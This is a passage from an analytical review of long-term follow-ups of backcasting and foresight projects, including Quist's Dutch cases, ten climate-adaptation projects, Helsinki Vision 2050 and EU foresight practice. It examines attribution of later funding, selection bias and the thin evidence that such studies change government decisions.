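Quist acknowledged many of the limits. He wrote that the cases could not show which factors mattered most or how they affected one another, and that a project might need all of them at once. He thought the outside influences were too specific to each case to generalise from with confidence. He also called for studies of more projects, including some in other countries, and over longer periods. His advice to organisers is firmer. For example, he tells them not to keep several visions in one project.

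The history of each case is the best defence of his conclusions, and it does not depend on counting features. A reader can check whether a factor was visibly at work when something continued or stopped.

The presence of a champion explains the difference fairly well. If Jansen or someone like him had not suggested the subject to the research council, Profetas would probably have studied something else. The household nutrition project had no one of that standing to recommend it to a funder.

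The role of participants' contributions is less clear. Gist-brocades helped pay for the protein project, and DSM continued the work after taking over the company. But a company that pays to join a project is usually interested already, and Quist describes such contributions as a possible sign of interest. Persuading a reluctant company to pay may therefore not have the same result.

The advice about a single vision has the least support. Each of the household project's proposals drew on one vision or part of one, and nothing suggests that the funders objected to the project having three. Having several visions may well have divided people's attention, as Quist argues, but the follow-up stopped because three funding applications failed.

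Those applications also show how much could depend on chance. If NIDO had chosen both of the €450,000 proposals, the household project would have led to €900,000 of further work on a budget of about €200,000, or €4.50 for every euro. That is similar to the figures for protein foods (€3.25 to €6.25) and shared land use (€4 to €8.75). Better-connected organisers might have been more likely to win, so the refusals may not have been pure luck. But when only one proposal can win, small differences between proposals can lead to very large differences in funding.

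### How much of the money to credit to a study

The ratios above assume that each project caused everything Quist linked to it. That assumption matters a lot in the protein case, where the project cost about €2 million and Quist's estimates of later funding add up to roughly €6.5 million to €12.5 million. They consist of €1.5 million for Profetas, €5 million to €10 million for product development and supply chains in companies, and less than €500,000 each for the activities of the environment ministry and public interest groups.

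If the project caused all of this, it brought in between €3.25 and €6.25 for each euro spent. If it caused half, it brought in €3.25 million to €6.25 million, or about €1.60 to €3.10 per euro. If it caused a tenth, it brought in €650,000 to €1.25 million, which is less than the project cost. To break even, it would need to have caused about 16% of the higher total or 31% of the lower one.

A single percentage for all activities is crude because the evidence for each varies. The research council would probably have funded some environmental research anyway, so it might be reasonable to attribute half of the Profetas funding to the project. A tenth may be enough for the companies, because they had their own commercial reasons and their total appears to include Campina's spending on Valess, which was probably not an effect of the project. The ministry's work and the public events are easier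 to trace to the project, so we can assume all of that money counts. These guesses give a total of between €1.25 million and €2.75 million, which is close to what the project cost.

These sums are what other organisations spent, not benefits to the environment, and some of the money would otherwise have gone to different research. Even as a measure of influence, they depend mostly on guesses about how much of the later funding the project caused. The plausible share varies by a factor of ten, while the high estimate of later funding is only about twice the low one. More exact accounts would therefore help less than asking DSM's managers what they would have developed if Gist-brocades had never joined the project.

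## Later follow-ups of backcasting and visioning projects, 2008 to 2026

Quist had asked for follow-ups of more projects, including some outside the Netherlands. The broadest attempt came sixteen years after his thesis. *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compared ten projects from Africa, Europe and North America. All ten dealt with climate change, and most were about how a region could adapt to floods, drought or rising seas. Van der Voorn's doctoral thesis, *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management* (2023), which Quist helped to supervise, reprints the comparison and gives the scores for each case.

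### Ten climate projects on three continents

The authors needed detailed information on every project, so they chose projects they had taken part in. Whoever knew a project best assessed it from existing reports, articles and project documents, then discussed the result with the others. This method takes much less work than Quist's, which involved interviewing people and tracing the money behind each later activity.

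The three questions about impact were whether the results had entered formal decision-making, whether there were follow-up activities, and whether there was broader spin-off in science, society or policy. The projects ended between 2008 and 2019, four to fifteen years before publication. But nobody revisited them at a set interval, and the latest dated effects in the two most successful cases are from 2015.

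The table groups the projects by the impact the authors reported. The last column names a co-author whose earlier work on the project they cite.

| Reported impact | Project | Started by | What followed | Co-author with earlier work on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | South Africa: water strategy for the Breede-Overberg area, 2009–2010 | Government | The minister endorsed the strategy, and an agency began to carry it out | van der Voorn |
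| Significant | Netherlands: Rhine-Meuse estuary, 2010–2011 | Government | Results informed decisions in a national water programme | van der Voorn |
| Not significant, although results entered formal decisions | Sweden: adaptation in two municipalities, 2013 | Researchers | Some local follow-up and spin-off | Carlsson-Kanyama |
| Limited | United States: water management in New Orleans, 2010 | Private think tank | Partnerships and efforts to raise awareness | van der Voorn |
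| Limited | Canada: flood-prone municipality of Delta, 2005–2008 | Local government and researchers | Local politicians became more aware of the risks; a neighbouring city did a similar study | Sheppard |
| Limited | Sweden: future of forests, 2014 | Researchers | An academic paper and some local spin-off | Carlsson-Kanyama |
| Limited | Europe: local and regional water scenarios, 2006–2011 | Researchers | Further research | Kok |
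| Mainly scientific | Europe: continental water scenarios, 2006–2011 | Researchers | Later European studies used the scenarios | Kok |
| Some | United Kingdom: transport emissions in London, 2007–2009 | Researchers | Research by the transport department; use by planners and consultants | Hickman |
| No separate verdict | Netherlands: the river Overijsselse Vecht, 2017–2019 | Researchers | Spin-off in science | None cited |

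Governments started both projects that had significant impact. In South Africa, a public agency writing a water strategy used backcasting to get from a single shared vision to short-term steps. It held open meetings in six parts of the area, and poor black farmers got training so they could take part. After the minister endorsed the strategy in July 2011, the agency received money and wider legal responsibilities. The Dutch project started from three existing visions for the estuary. At two workshops in spring 2011, a group made up mainly of experts used these visions to explore pathways for the Delta Programme, the national effort on flood protection and fresh water.

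Researchers started six of the ten projects, and none of the six had significant impact. Only three projects had a commissioner, meaning an authority that ordered the work and had an interest in using it, and only those three had results that entered formal decisions. If commissioning were unrelated to use, the chance of this exact match would be about 1 in 120.

The South African case is consistent with Quist's finding on institutional protection, but it is better evidence for the effect of commissioning than for the effect of backcasting, because an authority that orders a plan usually adopts one, whatever method its planners use. To show that backcasting made a difference, an evaluator would have to compare the South African strategy with water strategies that other agencies wrote without backcasting.

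Van der Voorn and colleagues conclude that entering formal decisions is "necessary but insufficient" for impact. This conclusion is partly circular, because they also count entering formal decisions as one of three signs of impact and give it as their reason for rating two projects highly.

Two of the other scores, for follow-up activities and participants' commitment to the results, can't separate successful projects from unsuccessful ones because all ten projects got a yes on both. The Swedish forest project got a yes for follow-up activities even though its case description says there was no specific follow-up. If participants were committed in every project and eight of the ten still had no significant impact, enthusiasm at the end of a project is weak evidence that it will have an impact. Quist had found much the same about individual learning.

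#### Where the ten cases differ from the Dutch ones

Money mattered less than Quist's three cases might suggest. Both European water projects cost more than €1 million and had little effect outside research, while the South African and Dutch estuary projects cost between €100,000 and €500,000. These projects don't contradict Quist's view that a sufficient budget is a necessary condition, but they do suggest that a large budget can't make up for having no one to use the results.

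Quist earlier told organisers to avoid having several visions in one project, but he and his co-authors now recommend several as a way of dealing with uncertainty about how the climate will develop. Their scores don't suggest that having several makes a project more likely to be used. The only project with a single vision had significant impact, compared with one of the nine with more than one.

The effect of participants' influence is harder to judge. In the Dutch comparison, the household nutrition project gave participants the most say over content and had the least effect. Among the ten climate projects, the scores show high influence only in the two most successful ones. But the accompanying chapter describes influence as high only in South Africa and medium in the Dutch estuary project. With so few cases, changing that one score to medium removes most of the pattern.

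The ten cases are also less independent than they appear. The two European cases come from the same research project, SCENES. Van der Voorn had worked on both of the most successful projects, which could have made him generous, but he had also worked on the New Orleans project, which received a low rating. He and his co-authors write that researchers need some distance from a project to avoid bias in interpreting it, and this reasoning counts against how they selected their cases.

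They also left out learning, power relations, and opposition from people who had not been invited. They mention that effects tend to remain niches after five to ten years, but that statement comes from the earlier Dutch work, and the ten cases do not test it. They recommend a study over a longer period.

### Nine principles and the evidence for them

In *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (January 2026), van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach drew nine principles from these results and other literature. They want water managers to move from small adjustments to fundamental changes in how societies live with water, and they think backcasting can give those changes a direction.

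They call three of the principles new. Organisers should say how large a change they want, allow for switching between pathways as conditions change, and use advanced computer models. The other six come from older work on backcasting and related methods:

- attention to justice and power
- broad participation
- a long-term perspective
- experts from several disciplines
- visions that guide action in the near term
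- a combination of different tools

The article supports each principle with references and reasoning. It contains no new follow-up of any project and does not test whether projects that follow the principles achieve more, so the list is advice from experienced practitioners.

The scores from the ten cases allow a rough check of the three new principles. One of the six projects that used modelling and simulation had significant impact, as did one of the four that didn't use them. The authors recommend modelling to improve the analysis, and it may well do so, but these cases give no reason to expect it to make anyone more likely to use the results.

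Only the Dutch estuary project had long-term pathways that allowed for switching. It did well, but so did the South African project, which had no such pathways. The evidence for ambitious visions is slightly better. The appendix to the thesis lists six projects whose visions had elements of fundamental change, including both of the successful ones. But the main text gives the number as nine, so it isn't clear how the criterion was applied.

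The nine principles do not include having a commissioner who wants the results, which is the factor with the most support in the ten cases. An organiser could follow all nine and still produce a report that no authority had asked for.

### Two regional transition labs

A sustainability transition lab brings together people from many organisations, often for several years, to explore and try out changes in a system such as a region's energy system. In *Comparing sustainability transition labs across process, effects and impacts*, Holmén, Williams and Holmberg (2022) studied two labs that used backcasting, Climate 2030 in West Sweden and the Energy Futures Lab in Alberta, Canada.

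They distinguished three categories. *Process* covers how fair and suitable the work was. *Effects* are short- and medium-term results, such as new skills, networks, reports and policy changes. *Impacts* are lasting changes in the system itself, including who governs it and how much it pollutes. The distinction makes it harder for an evaluator to present a good workshop as evidence that the energy system changed.

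The evidence consisted of surveys, interviews, observations and planning documents that researchers had already collected for each lab. For the long-term impacts of the Swedish lab, the authors relied mainly on news and opinion articles and on interviews with the people who had run it. They submitted their article in April 2021, about five years after the Swedish process ended and three years after the first phase of the Canadian one. All three authors had studied or evaluated the labs closely, and Holmberg had helped to devise the backcasting steps that the Swedish organisers adapted.

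#### West Sweden

The regional council and the county administrative board ran the Swedish process from 2014 to 2016 to produce a climate strategy. About 100 people worked in five groups, on subjects such as energy, travel and consumption, and each group met for two or three half-days. Surveys before and after the process showed that participants had gained a clearer picture of a region without fossil fuels and of what would have to change. Their trust in one another, their networks and the priority they gave to climate in decisions hardly changed. Quist had found the same gap between individual learning and joint action in the household nutrition project.

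The authorities adopted the strategy anyway, because the purpose of the process had been to write one. The strategy contains 80 areas for action and four roles for the region, which include leading by example and supporting innovation. These roles are the best sign that the process changed the content of the plan. The need for them became clear when experts struggled to calculate how much each proposal would cut emissions, since many proposals involved social as well as technical change. The roles and priorities then became part of the Regional Development Strategy, which directs regional spending, though Holmén and colleagues give no amounts.

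Participants or officials dropped some of the most radical ideas as too vague or politically impossible. Some participants were disappointed that politicians wanted proposals to be transformative yet ready to carry out within current structures, which seemed almost contradictory. Organisers hoped to return to the discarded ideas in later meetings. Backcasting may therefore have widened the discussion more than the strategy.

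Organisations could also sign the strategy and pledge to reduce their emissions. In a 2018 survey, a third of the signatories said that signing had affected their work. This finding is self-reported and concerns the pledge more than the backcasting that came before it.

Preem, an oil company whose refinery was the region's largest emitter, signed as well. It had been absent from the group where participants most wanted to hear from it, and it later planned an expansion that would have cancelled out the region's emission cuts since 1990. The county administrative board cited the strategy and its fossil-free target when it commented on Preem's application. The board thus used the vision in an actual decision several years later, although the authors don't show that it affected the outcome. A critic used it similarly in a 2017 newspaper article, arguing that the region's new transport plan hardly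 matched its climate strategy.

#### Alberta

The Energy Futures Lab brought together more than 60 people from oil companies, renewable energy firms, governments, universities, environmental groups and First Nations. Most of its money came from a foundation financed by Suncor, one of Canada's largest oil companies. Some participants thought the oil industry had captured the lab, and its projects did depend heavily on funding from fossil fuel companies.

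The clearest effect was at Emissions Reduction Alberta, a public agency that invests revenue from the province's carbon levy in cleaner technology. Members of the lab commented on the agency's technology plan and urged it to consider how technologies depend on one another. An agency representative said in an interview that this had not influenced individual investments but had helped shape its business plan and calls for proposals. In a call on geothermal energy, for example, the agency saw a need to consider the electricity grid and storage too. The lab therefore changed how the agency funded clean technology, which it would have funded anyway.

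In Edmonton, contacts made through the lab led officials to consult a wider range of people on their energy strategy. Other organisations created jobs or shifted investments, but most never mention the lab publicly except in funding announcements. The study could not establish how much the lab had contributed or whether the changes would last. Meanwhile, a new provincial government was investing in pipelines.

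Holmén and colleagues present their conclusions on long-term impact as insights rather than findings because they could not separate the labs' effects from those of everything else happening at the time. Their study supports Quist's account of how effects begin, but it was done too early to show whether they last.

### Municipal visions in Sweden and Finland

In two workshops during the 2013 project with two Swedish municipalities, civil servants described five versions of a community that had fully adapted to climate change within 20 to 30 years. They then identified the outside decision-makers the municipalities depended on to get there. According to the ten-case comparison, the results entered formal decisions, but it does not identify those decisions or the money involved. The project still achieved little, possibly because the outside decision-makers had not helped to create the visions.

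Weddfelt, Vaccari and Tudor (2016) interviewed 13 municipalities in the Swedish county of Östergötland for *The development of environmental visions and strategies at the municipal level*. They found that some municipalities were much better than others at developing and carrying out their visions. The reasons included who took part, the time horizon of the visions, and what each municipality called an environmental strategy. The study helps explain why implementation varies, but it covers municipal practice in general and does not follow up particular backcasting projects.

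#### Greater Helsinki Vision 2050

In 2006, fourteen municipalities around Helsinki, together with the environment ministry and the Finnish Association of Architects, announced an international competition for ideas about the region in 2050. They received 109 entries, and nine won awards in December 2007. The jury encouraged the municipalities to use ideas from all the winners. A team then extracted more than 250 ideas and discussed them with experts and residents. At the main workshop, experts judged the ideas twice, first playing a future resident and then in their professional role. The final report arranged the most promising ideas on a timeline from 2008 to 2050.

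In *Metropolitan Vision Making*, Neuvonen and Ache followed events until 2014, about six years after the workshops. They wrote a detailed narrative based on their own participation and looked for changes in how the municipalities planned and cooperated. They acknowledge that nobody officially planned the process as backcasting, so calling it that is partly their own interpretation.

The immediate result was small. A joint group of the municipalities received the report in 2008 but took no formal decision on it. At the end of 2009 the municipalities agreed on a common vision of a dynamic, low-carbon region with good public transport and a compact core surrounded by distinctive centres. Neuvonen and Ache describe this vision as the lowest common denominator of what the fourteen municipalities wanted, and note that almost any European city could have written it.

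The most specific trace dates from April 2014, when the region approved criteria for its new land-use and transport plans. These called for a structural plan reaching beyond 2050, a vision of the solutions for 2040, and an implementation plan up to 2025. Long-term visions had previously had no formal status in Finnish planning. Neuvonen and Ache show only that the new format resembles backcasting, and they cite no official or document that connects it to the 2008 work. If it did come from that work, it is a good example of institutionalisation.

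They also suggest that the vision helped the municipalities to cooperate. This is doubtful because the cooperation clearly began before the vision, though the vision may have made it easier. Ache, Lehtovuori and colleagues (2008) state in the foreword to their report that the municipalities had agreed in 2005 to prepare a joint strategy for land use, housing and transport. They list the competition as one product of this cooperation, alongside a programme for carrying out the strategy and an agreement with the state on housing. The national government later made money for large infrastructure projects conditional on such joint agreements, which gave the municipalities another strong reason to plan together.

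According to *Polycentricity as spatial imaginary*, a study of the Helsinki city plan, public authorities at different levels had agreed that the region should develop around several centres, but a ruling later revealed that they had never agreed on what this meant in practice. An evaluator who had read only the 2009 vision could easily have recorded joint learning as an outcome.

Aleksi Neuvonen and Peter Ache, who wrote the Helsinki account, had both worked on the follow-up process in 2008. Before that, Neuvonen was on a team that won second prize in the competition. *Re-focusing on the Future*, his doctoral thesis, includes the later journal version of the account and describes how the prize led to the follow-up assignment. Ache was one of his supervisors. Their closeness to the work probably explains why the account is so detailed, and they are frank about the bland vision and the lack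 of a formal decision. But they also had the most reason to see traces of backcasting in a 2014 planning document.

The region's government changed less than many competition entries had proposed. Several would have abolished municipal borders or strengthened cooperation across them. In August 2014 the national coalition agreed to set up an elected regional council from 2017, but according to Neuvonen's thesis, the region still has no formal administrative structure or planning power.

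### What gets followed up

Follow-ups after five years or more appear to be very rare. There are more than 750 papers on backcasting, yet Kishita and colleagues found only a few attempts at systematic comparison, and two of their three examples are Quist's study and the ten-case comparison. Besides Quist's work, the Helsinki account and most of the ten climate cases meet the five-year threshold. People who had taken part in the projects carried out all of these evaluations. Other follow-ups may exist in municipal files or consultants' reports. Work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have filled the gap, and the 2026 article on water management still describes evaluations of backcasting as limited.

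The later studies mostly suggest the same kind of effect as the Dutch ones. In South Africa, the Dutch estuary, West Sweden and Helsinki, an authority was already planning when the backcasting or visioning began. The same was true of the 2001 plan for eastern Winterswijk. In such cases, a project can realistically be expected to change the plan, and the best evidence is a feature that planners would not normally have included, like West Sweden's four roles. None of the later studies identifies a decision that an authority would never have considered without the project, and none traces money from a vision to a budget line.

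These studies can't show how often backcasting has such effects, because successful projects are easier to follow up. They leave plans, budgets and staff whom researchers can still contact. A project that collapses may leave only a report, and its organisers have little reason to write about it ten years later.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects influenced a decision, and that researchers later study half of those 20 but only one in ten of the other 80. They will have studied ten successes and eight failures, so their readers will think that 56% of projects succeed, when the true figure is 20%. Readers will also find it hard to learn why some projects succeed, since that requires comparing them with failures. For instance, the ten climate projects all had committed participants, so they can't show what happens without that commitment.

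There may also be a bias in the other direction. Academics write most of the published follow-ups, usually about projects that academics started. In the ten-case comparison, authorities used those projects least. Ministries and companies that use backcasting for their own planning have less reason to publish, so some of the most influential exercises may be missing from the literature. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the typical research project probably doesn't change much, since most published cases had small effects.

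A funder could avoid much of the problem by deciding which projects to follow before anyone knows how they turn out, or by following all of them. The Dutch government programme of the 1990s would have suited this approach because its sixteen backcasting projects shared a method and a sponsor. Quist's long-term study covered two of them.

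## What evaluations of government scenario studies found

The literature on scenarios and other foresight work in government is much larger than the one on backcasting, so it offers a check on the few backcasting follow-ups. However, most of these studies are exploratory. If officials test a plan against several possible futures and it holds up in all of them, they may sensibly leave it alone, and an evaluator will find no changed decision even though the study served its purpose. A backcast should lead to particular steps, so it is a clearer failure when nobody takes any. Success rates for exploratory scenarios are therefore a poor guide to backcasting. Evidence about the obstacles to using long-term studies in national and local government is more relevant, because many of those obstacles have little to do with the method.

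### Fifty-two sources and one comparison of results

RAND researchers carried out the review behind the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). They asked practitioners and academics to suggest evaluations of scenarios, then used reference lists and citation indexes to find earlier and later ones. They found 52 sources and were sure they had missed some important ones. Much of this literature is not about the effects of scenarios, since four of the sources classify types of scenario and another 22 deal mainly with which types suit which situations.

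The researchers found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim for scenarios. One of them, Robert Lempert, had helped develop scenario methods that the review recommends to governments, so he had no obvious motive to understate the benefits.

Only one study in the pool, Phelps and colleagues (2001), measured how scenario use related to an organisation's performance. It covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. According to the review's main text, scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital. However, the review's bibliography cites Harries (2003), who described the results as mixed for water companies and, for IT companies, as better on profit than on customer-related measures. Even the favourable reading shows only a correlation, and the profits may have come first, because a profitable company can more easily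 spare its managers for workshops.

Most of the other evidence concerns what people thought or learned at the time. In southern California, Groves and colleagues (2008) showed the managers, staff and elected officials of a water agency three ways of describing an uncertain climate. Participants found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand, but got less of the planning information they needed from them. They rated scenarios selected by computer analysis as the most useful for choosing between plans and the hardest to explain. The study compared methods directly, but it measured reactions in a workshop, not what the agency later built. In a laboratory experiment that Schoemaker reported, people who used scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests they had become less overconfident.

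Hulme and Dessai (2008) distinguish three kinds of success for a scenario study: the future turned out as described, later decisions proved robust, or people took part and learned. The European Environment Agency found some evidence that people took part and learned. It found no study that had gone back to organisations that used scenarios and thoroughly tested whether their strategies had proved robust.

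The evidence on use was not much better. A review of climate scenarios by Parson and colleagues (2007) found that researchers mostly used them for further modelling and analysis, much as they later did with the European water scenarios in the ten-case comparison. *Impact of technology foresight* (2013), a working paper for the British foundation Nesta, similarly described foresight's effect on innovation as usually indirect.

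### Why public bodies find long-term studies hard to use

A company that commissions scenarios usually has a board that can act on them. The European Environment Agency noted that a single client is often hard to find in government, because environmental problems cut across departments that each have their own legitimate aims. This fits the ten climate projects, where only the three with a commissioner produced results that entered formal decisions. The agency also warned that long-term thinking can't provide a technical fix where short-term political or economic concerns drive decisions.

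Disagreement inside a public body doesn't always stop a study. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The team had built its scenarios on two axes, each representing an important uncertainty, but its members held three conflicting views of what the axes were for. They never resolved this, and published several documents that treated the axes differently. A backcasting group can't leave its disagreements unresolved as easily, because it has to choose a desired future before it can work back from it.

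Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) found that managers may reject scenarios that identify a threat they have no workable response to. Backcasting may have an advantage here, because a backcast includes a list of responses. But officials can drop those responses just as easily if they consider them politically impossible, as they did with some of the more radical ideas in West Sweden.

An organisation may also be ready to act before a study begins, so an evaluator may later credit the study with some readiness that was already there. Wright and colleagues (2008) compared a successful scenario project with an unsuccessful one and argued that interviewing participants beforehand could help show how receptive an organisation would be.

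### Two studies in Limburg after ten years

Sofia van Holsteijn's *Foresight in hindsight* (2019) followed up two studies in the Dutch province of Limburg more than ten years after they began. One was exploratory and the other used backcasting, so her work is one of the few attempts to compare the two approaches over such a long period. She held 21 interviews, read the studies and related policy documents, and used public statistics to check how the region had developed.

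The provincial government produced the exploratory study in 2006. It described four futures for Limburg, which differed in how global or regional the world became and in whether people valued efficiency or solidarity. The study was presented as useful for three policy documents, but Van Holsteijn found it mentioned in only one, the province's 2006 plan, and several interviewees said officials had used it very indirectly even there. The clearest benefit was that a small group of people began to think more about the future and had better-structured discussions.

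Several trends also moved outside the range of the four scenarios. Other kinds of scenario studies can miss surprises too. Van Notten and colleagues (2005) compared 22 scenario studies, some exploratory and some meant to support decisions, and found that half did not deal with sudden breaks.

The backcasting study ran from 2001 to 2004 and concerned Parkstad, an urban region in the south of the province. Local administrators had concluded at a conference that the region lacked a clear direction. A group of officials and people from civil society then analysed the region's problems, explored scenarios, and worked back from a vision for 2030. Their 2003 report set out five principles and action points in seven policy areas.

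People used this report, especially in housing, tourism and culture. Van Holsteijn lists five later plans and decisions that it influenced, including a 2008 plan for the city of Heerlen. Interviewees disagreed about how much it had mattered in particular areas, but agreed that it had little influence on the region's overall direction. Policy documents stopped referring to it within six years, when the vision still had about twenty years to run.

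| | Exploratory study | Backcasting study |
|---|---|---|
| Area and date of report | Province of Limburg, 2006 | Parkstad region, 2003 |
| Use in policy | One plan, very indirectly | Several plans, mainly in three policy areas |
| Lasting benefits that interviewees saw | Possibly more robust policy | New contacts, new ways of thinking, some policy measures and guidance |
| Main obstacles | No official status, poor communication, four abstract futures | Abstract actions, conflicting political interests, lack of investment |

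Van Holsteijn concluded that backcasting might suit regional policy better because it connects a vision to concrete measures. That is plausible, but one case of each kind can't show whether the method or the circumstances made the difference. Parkstad's administrators had wanted a direction before the work started, whereas the province never made its scenarios official. The Parkstad process also included a scenario workshop, so it wasn't a pure test of backcasting. Van Holsteijn was also closer to the Parkstad case, because she wrote her thesis at the Maastricht University institute that had designed and coordinated the process.

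Van Holsteijn's evidence on obstacles is stronger because it matches what the European Environment Agency found elsewhere. Interviewees described a four-year cycle in which elections changed both the priorities and the people. Politicians wanted to act rather than explore, and officials found it hard to turn four different futures into one policy. In both cases, newcomers did not remember the study. Van Holsteijn recommended attaching funding or an implementation programme to scenario reports and updating them every few years. She also thought that advocates should justify scenarios by their short-term benefits, because the literature had been far too optimistic about the long-term ones.

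### One-off exercises in European policymaking

Foresight has since become part of the official rules for EU policymaking. In *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation*, De Vito and Taffoni (2023) nevertheless describe a pattern of piecemeal or one-off exercises. Officials mostly use them to set agendas or draft policies, and rarely return to them when evaluating the results. De Vito and Taffoni base this description on earlier literature. Their own case studies of Wales, Portugal and the EU describe how governments organise foresight, but the studies don't measure its effects.

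Portugal's government closed its Department of Planning and Foresight in 2012 and did not create a successor, PlanAPP, until 2021, which shows how fragile such arrangements can be. In Wales, a 2015 law makes long-term thinking more secure by requiring 48 public bodies to show how they take the long term into account. Such a law helps evaluators because officials must describe their reasoning, but officials can also write the required explanation after they have made a decision.

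De Vito and Taffoni suggest using backcasting to set milestones and indicators for later evaluations. This is practical because a backcast already contains dated steps. If a backcast requires factories to be running by 2037, an evaluator can check in 2037 whether they are, and much earlier whether anyone has committed the money.

Suzana Elena Anghel (2024), of the European Parliament's research service, examined 63 impact assessments from January 2020 to December 2023. The European Commission prepares these analyses before proposing policies. Nine of them, or 14%, had support from a dedicated foresight study. More assessments included some foresight as time went on, but practice varied greatly between departments. The board that checks their quality asked for foresight to appear in the sections that define the problem and compare the policy options. Foresight in those sections could affect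 a choice, whereas a general passage on global trends probably won't.

The 14% figure does not measure influence, but Anghel's approach has an advantage over most follow-ups. She began with the policy documents, so her count includes the 54 assessments that had no dedicated study.

### Working backward from decisions

Wieke Pot (2020) took this approach much further in *Deciding for tomorrow, today*. Pot started from government investments in water infrastructure and asked what made some of them forward looking. Water infrastructure suits the question because it wears out, so governments have to decide what should replace it whether or not anyone has held a workshop about the future. For example, the Dutch government built seven combinations of locks and weirs on the river Meuse between 1918 and 1929, with a design life of about 100 years, and now has to decide what should replace them.

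Pot defines a forward-looking decision as one in which a government anticipates developments that could affect how well the infrastructure works in the long term. The main sample was 40 Dutch municipalities, and the measure, which Pot applied to municipal sewerage and drainage plans, has three parts:

- **The problem.** Does the plan deal with long-term developments, such as heavier rain?
- **The solution.** Is it robust, meaning that it will work in many different futures, or flexible, meaning that the municipality can change it as conditions change?
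- **The justification.** Does the municipality support its choice with ideas about the future, such as scenarios or a long-term vision?

Pot compared the municipalities using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, in which a researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 on the outcome and on each condition that might explain it, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. A condition counts as sufficient if, in nearly all cases, its score is no higher than the outcome's score. For example, a municipality that scored 0.8 for its use of planning tools but 0.3 for forward-looking decisions would be evidence against the claim that planning tools are sufficient.

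Pot concluded that developing decision-support tools is not sufficient for forward-looking decisions. This doesn't rule out that tools help when other conditions are present. The conclusion is more credible because decisions score higher on the third part of the measure if they use ideas about the future, which should make the link between tools and forward-looking decisions look stronger than it is.

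The theory behind the thesis may explain why tools are not enough. Pot treats decision-making as several fairly independent streams: problems, possible solutions, politics, and formal opportunities to choose. A scenario study or backcast may improve the first two, but it can't determine an election result or bring a budget date forward. In the canteen example, even a good study finished in 2027 would have missed the contract signed in 2026.

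A separate part of the thesis examines how long-term sustainability objectives become disconnected from investments. Pot identifies three mechanisms: budget compliance, goal satisfaction and risk avoidance. A government can therefore adopt a vision and still leave it out of the projects needed to achieve it. An evaluator who checks only whether the vision was officially adopted will miss this.

#### What the reverse method avoids

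All the backcasting follow-ups discussed so far started from projects, which favours successful projects and leaves out decisions made without any such study. Suppose 20 of 40 municipalities used a scenario study, and 12 of those 20 wrote forward-looking plans. A researcher who started from the studies would see 12 apparent successes. But if 10 of the other 20 municipalities also wrote such plans, the studies probably account for only about two of the 12. They may not account for even those two, since municipalities that use scenarios may also be larger and employ more engineers.

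Starting from decisions also avoids a problem with Quist's interviews, which asked questions in a leading order. An official asked "What influenced this plan?" can name a new law, a flood or a colleague as easily as a study.

The method is limited to sets of similar decisions that a researcher can identify in advance, such as drainage plans or catering contracts. It would probably have missed Profetas, the research programme that followed the protein foods project, unless someone had thought to examine research funding. Official plans may also cite a study that made no difference. And a decision can be forward-looking without leading toward any particular vision, as when a municipality prepares its sewers for heavier rain without having agreed on what kind of town it wants to be.

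Researchers could combine the two approaches where they know a decision is coming. Pot reports that the authorities expect to start deciding around 2030 on the future of the Maeslant barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges. Researchers could record now which options the authorities favour and which long-term studies they have read, then trace what changes and why.

### More foresight, but little on its effects

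Public bodies now do more foresight than they did when the European Environment Agency published its review, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have added little evidence about its effects on decisions. *Foresight activities within the EU Agencies Network on Scientific Advice (EU-ANSA) 2019–2024* (Ranieri, Chatzichristou and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey answered by 13 EU agencies, all of which were doing foresight work. Their scenarios usually looked 10 to 20 years ahead, compared with 10 years or less in a 2018 survey. The agencies also reported using more methods, although part of that increase may come from a change in the questionnaire, which asked agencies to name their methods in 2018 but let them tick methods on a list in 2024.

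The agencies said foresight helped them work with outside groups, plan their own programmes and inform policy. These are their own judgements, in a report their staff wrote. The agencies also agreed that they needed to integrate foresight more closely into their core work and turn it into concrete proposals for decision-makers.

The EU's drugs agency involved about 350 people in a study of the year 2030. Ranieri and colleagues credit the study with significant impact, including informed reflection on the agency's changing mandate. The agency received a revised mandate in July 2024, but prompting reflection on a mandate is a much smaller effect than changing it. To show that the study changed the mandate, an evaluator would need to find a provision in the new rules that came from the study.

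De Vito and Taffoni returned to the subject in a May 2026 article. ANZSOG, a school for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, summarizes the article in *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026). According to the summary, they identify a gap between what foresight exercises produce and what governments do, and a lack of agreed standards of quality. They propose a framework for making foresight more usable, but the summary reports no new data on whether governments used foresight. The OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* also calls processes for evaluating the impact of foresight underdeveloped.

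#### Swedish municipalities

Several recent studies have examined Swedish towns and cities. In their master's thesis, *Foresight in urban planning*, Andersson and Cedås (2025) studied 23 projects funded under a national call for work in 2024 and 2025. They analysed the project plans and interviewed participating municipalities, most of which felt that foresight lacked a connection to reality. The municipalities also stressed the need for support from managers and politicians. The projects were still running, so the thesis could not cover their outcomes.

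The municipality of Kungsbacka used backcasting to write an account of its own development up to 2035. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, lists four results: a proposal for including foresight in how the municipality is run, a collection of tools on a website, talks with other municipalities, and the use of imagined objects from the future in its communication. So far these are mainly material and conversations, but the proposal could make foresight a lasting part of the municipality's work if the municipality adopts it and keeps to it.

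Other Swedish work concerns what happens after a vision exists. In a project on municipalities in the southern region of Skåne, the research institute RISE found that they were often ambitious but lacked the ability to carry out political decisions. Coordinators had a lot of responsibility, often without enough authority or support. Lundmark argued in 2026 that participatory exercises can help municipalities anticipate the future if the institution commits to them and gives them a firm place in its structure. These findings agree with Pot's conclusion about tools and with the older Dutch evidence on institutional protection, but none of them traces a particular decision years later.

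The 23 funded projects would be good ones to evaluate, because nobody picked them for their results. Andersson and Cedås also classified the problems and goals in the project plans, so an evaluator in 2030 would have a baseline from a known date, even for projects that had failed by then.

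## AI pathway exercises since 2022 and what is known of their effects

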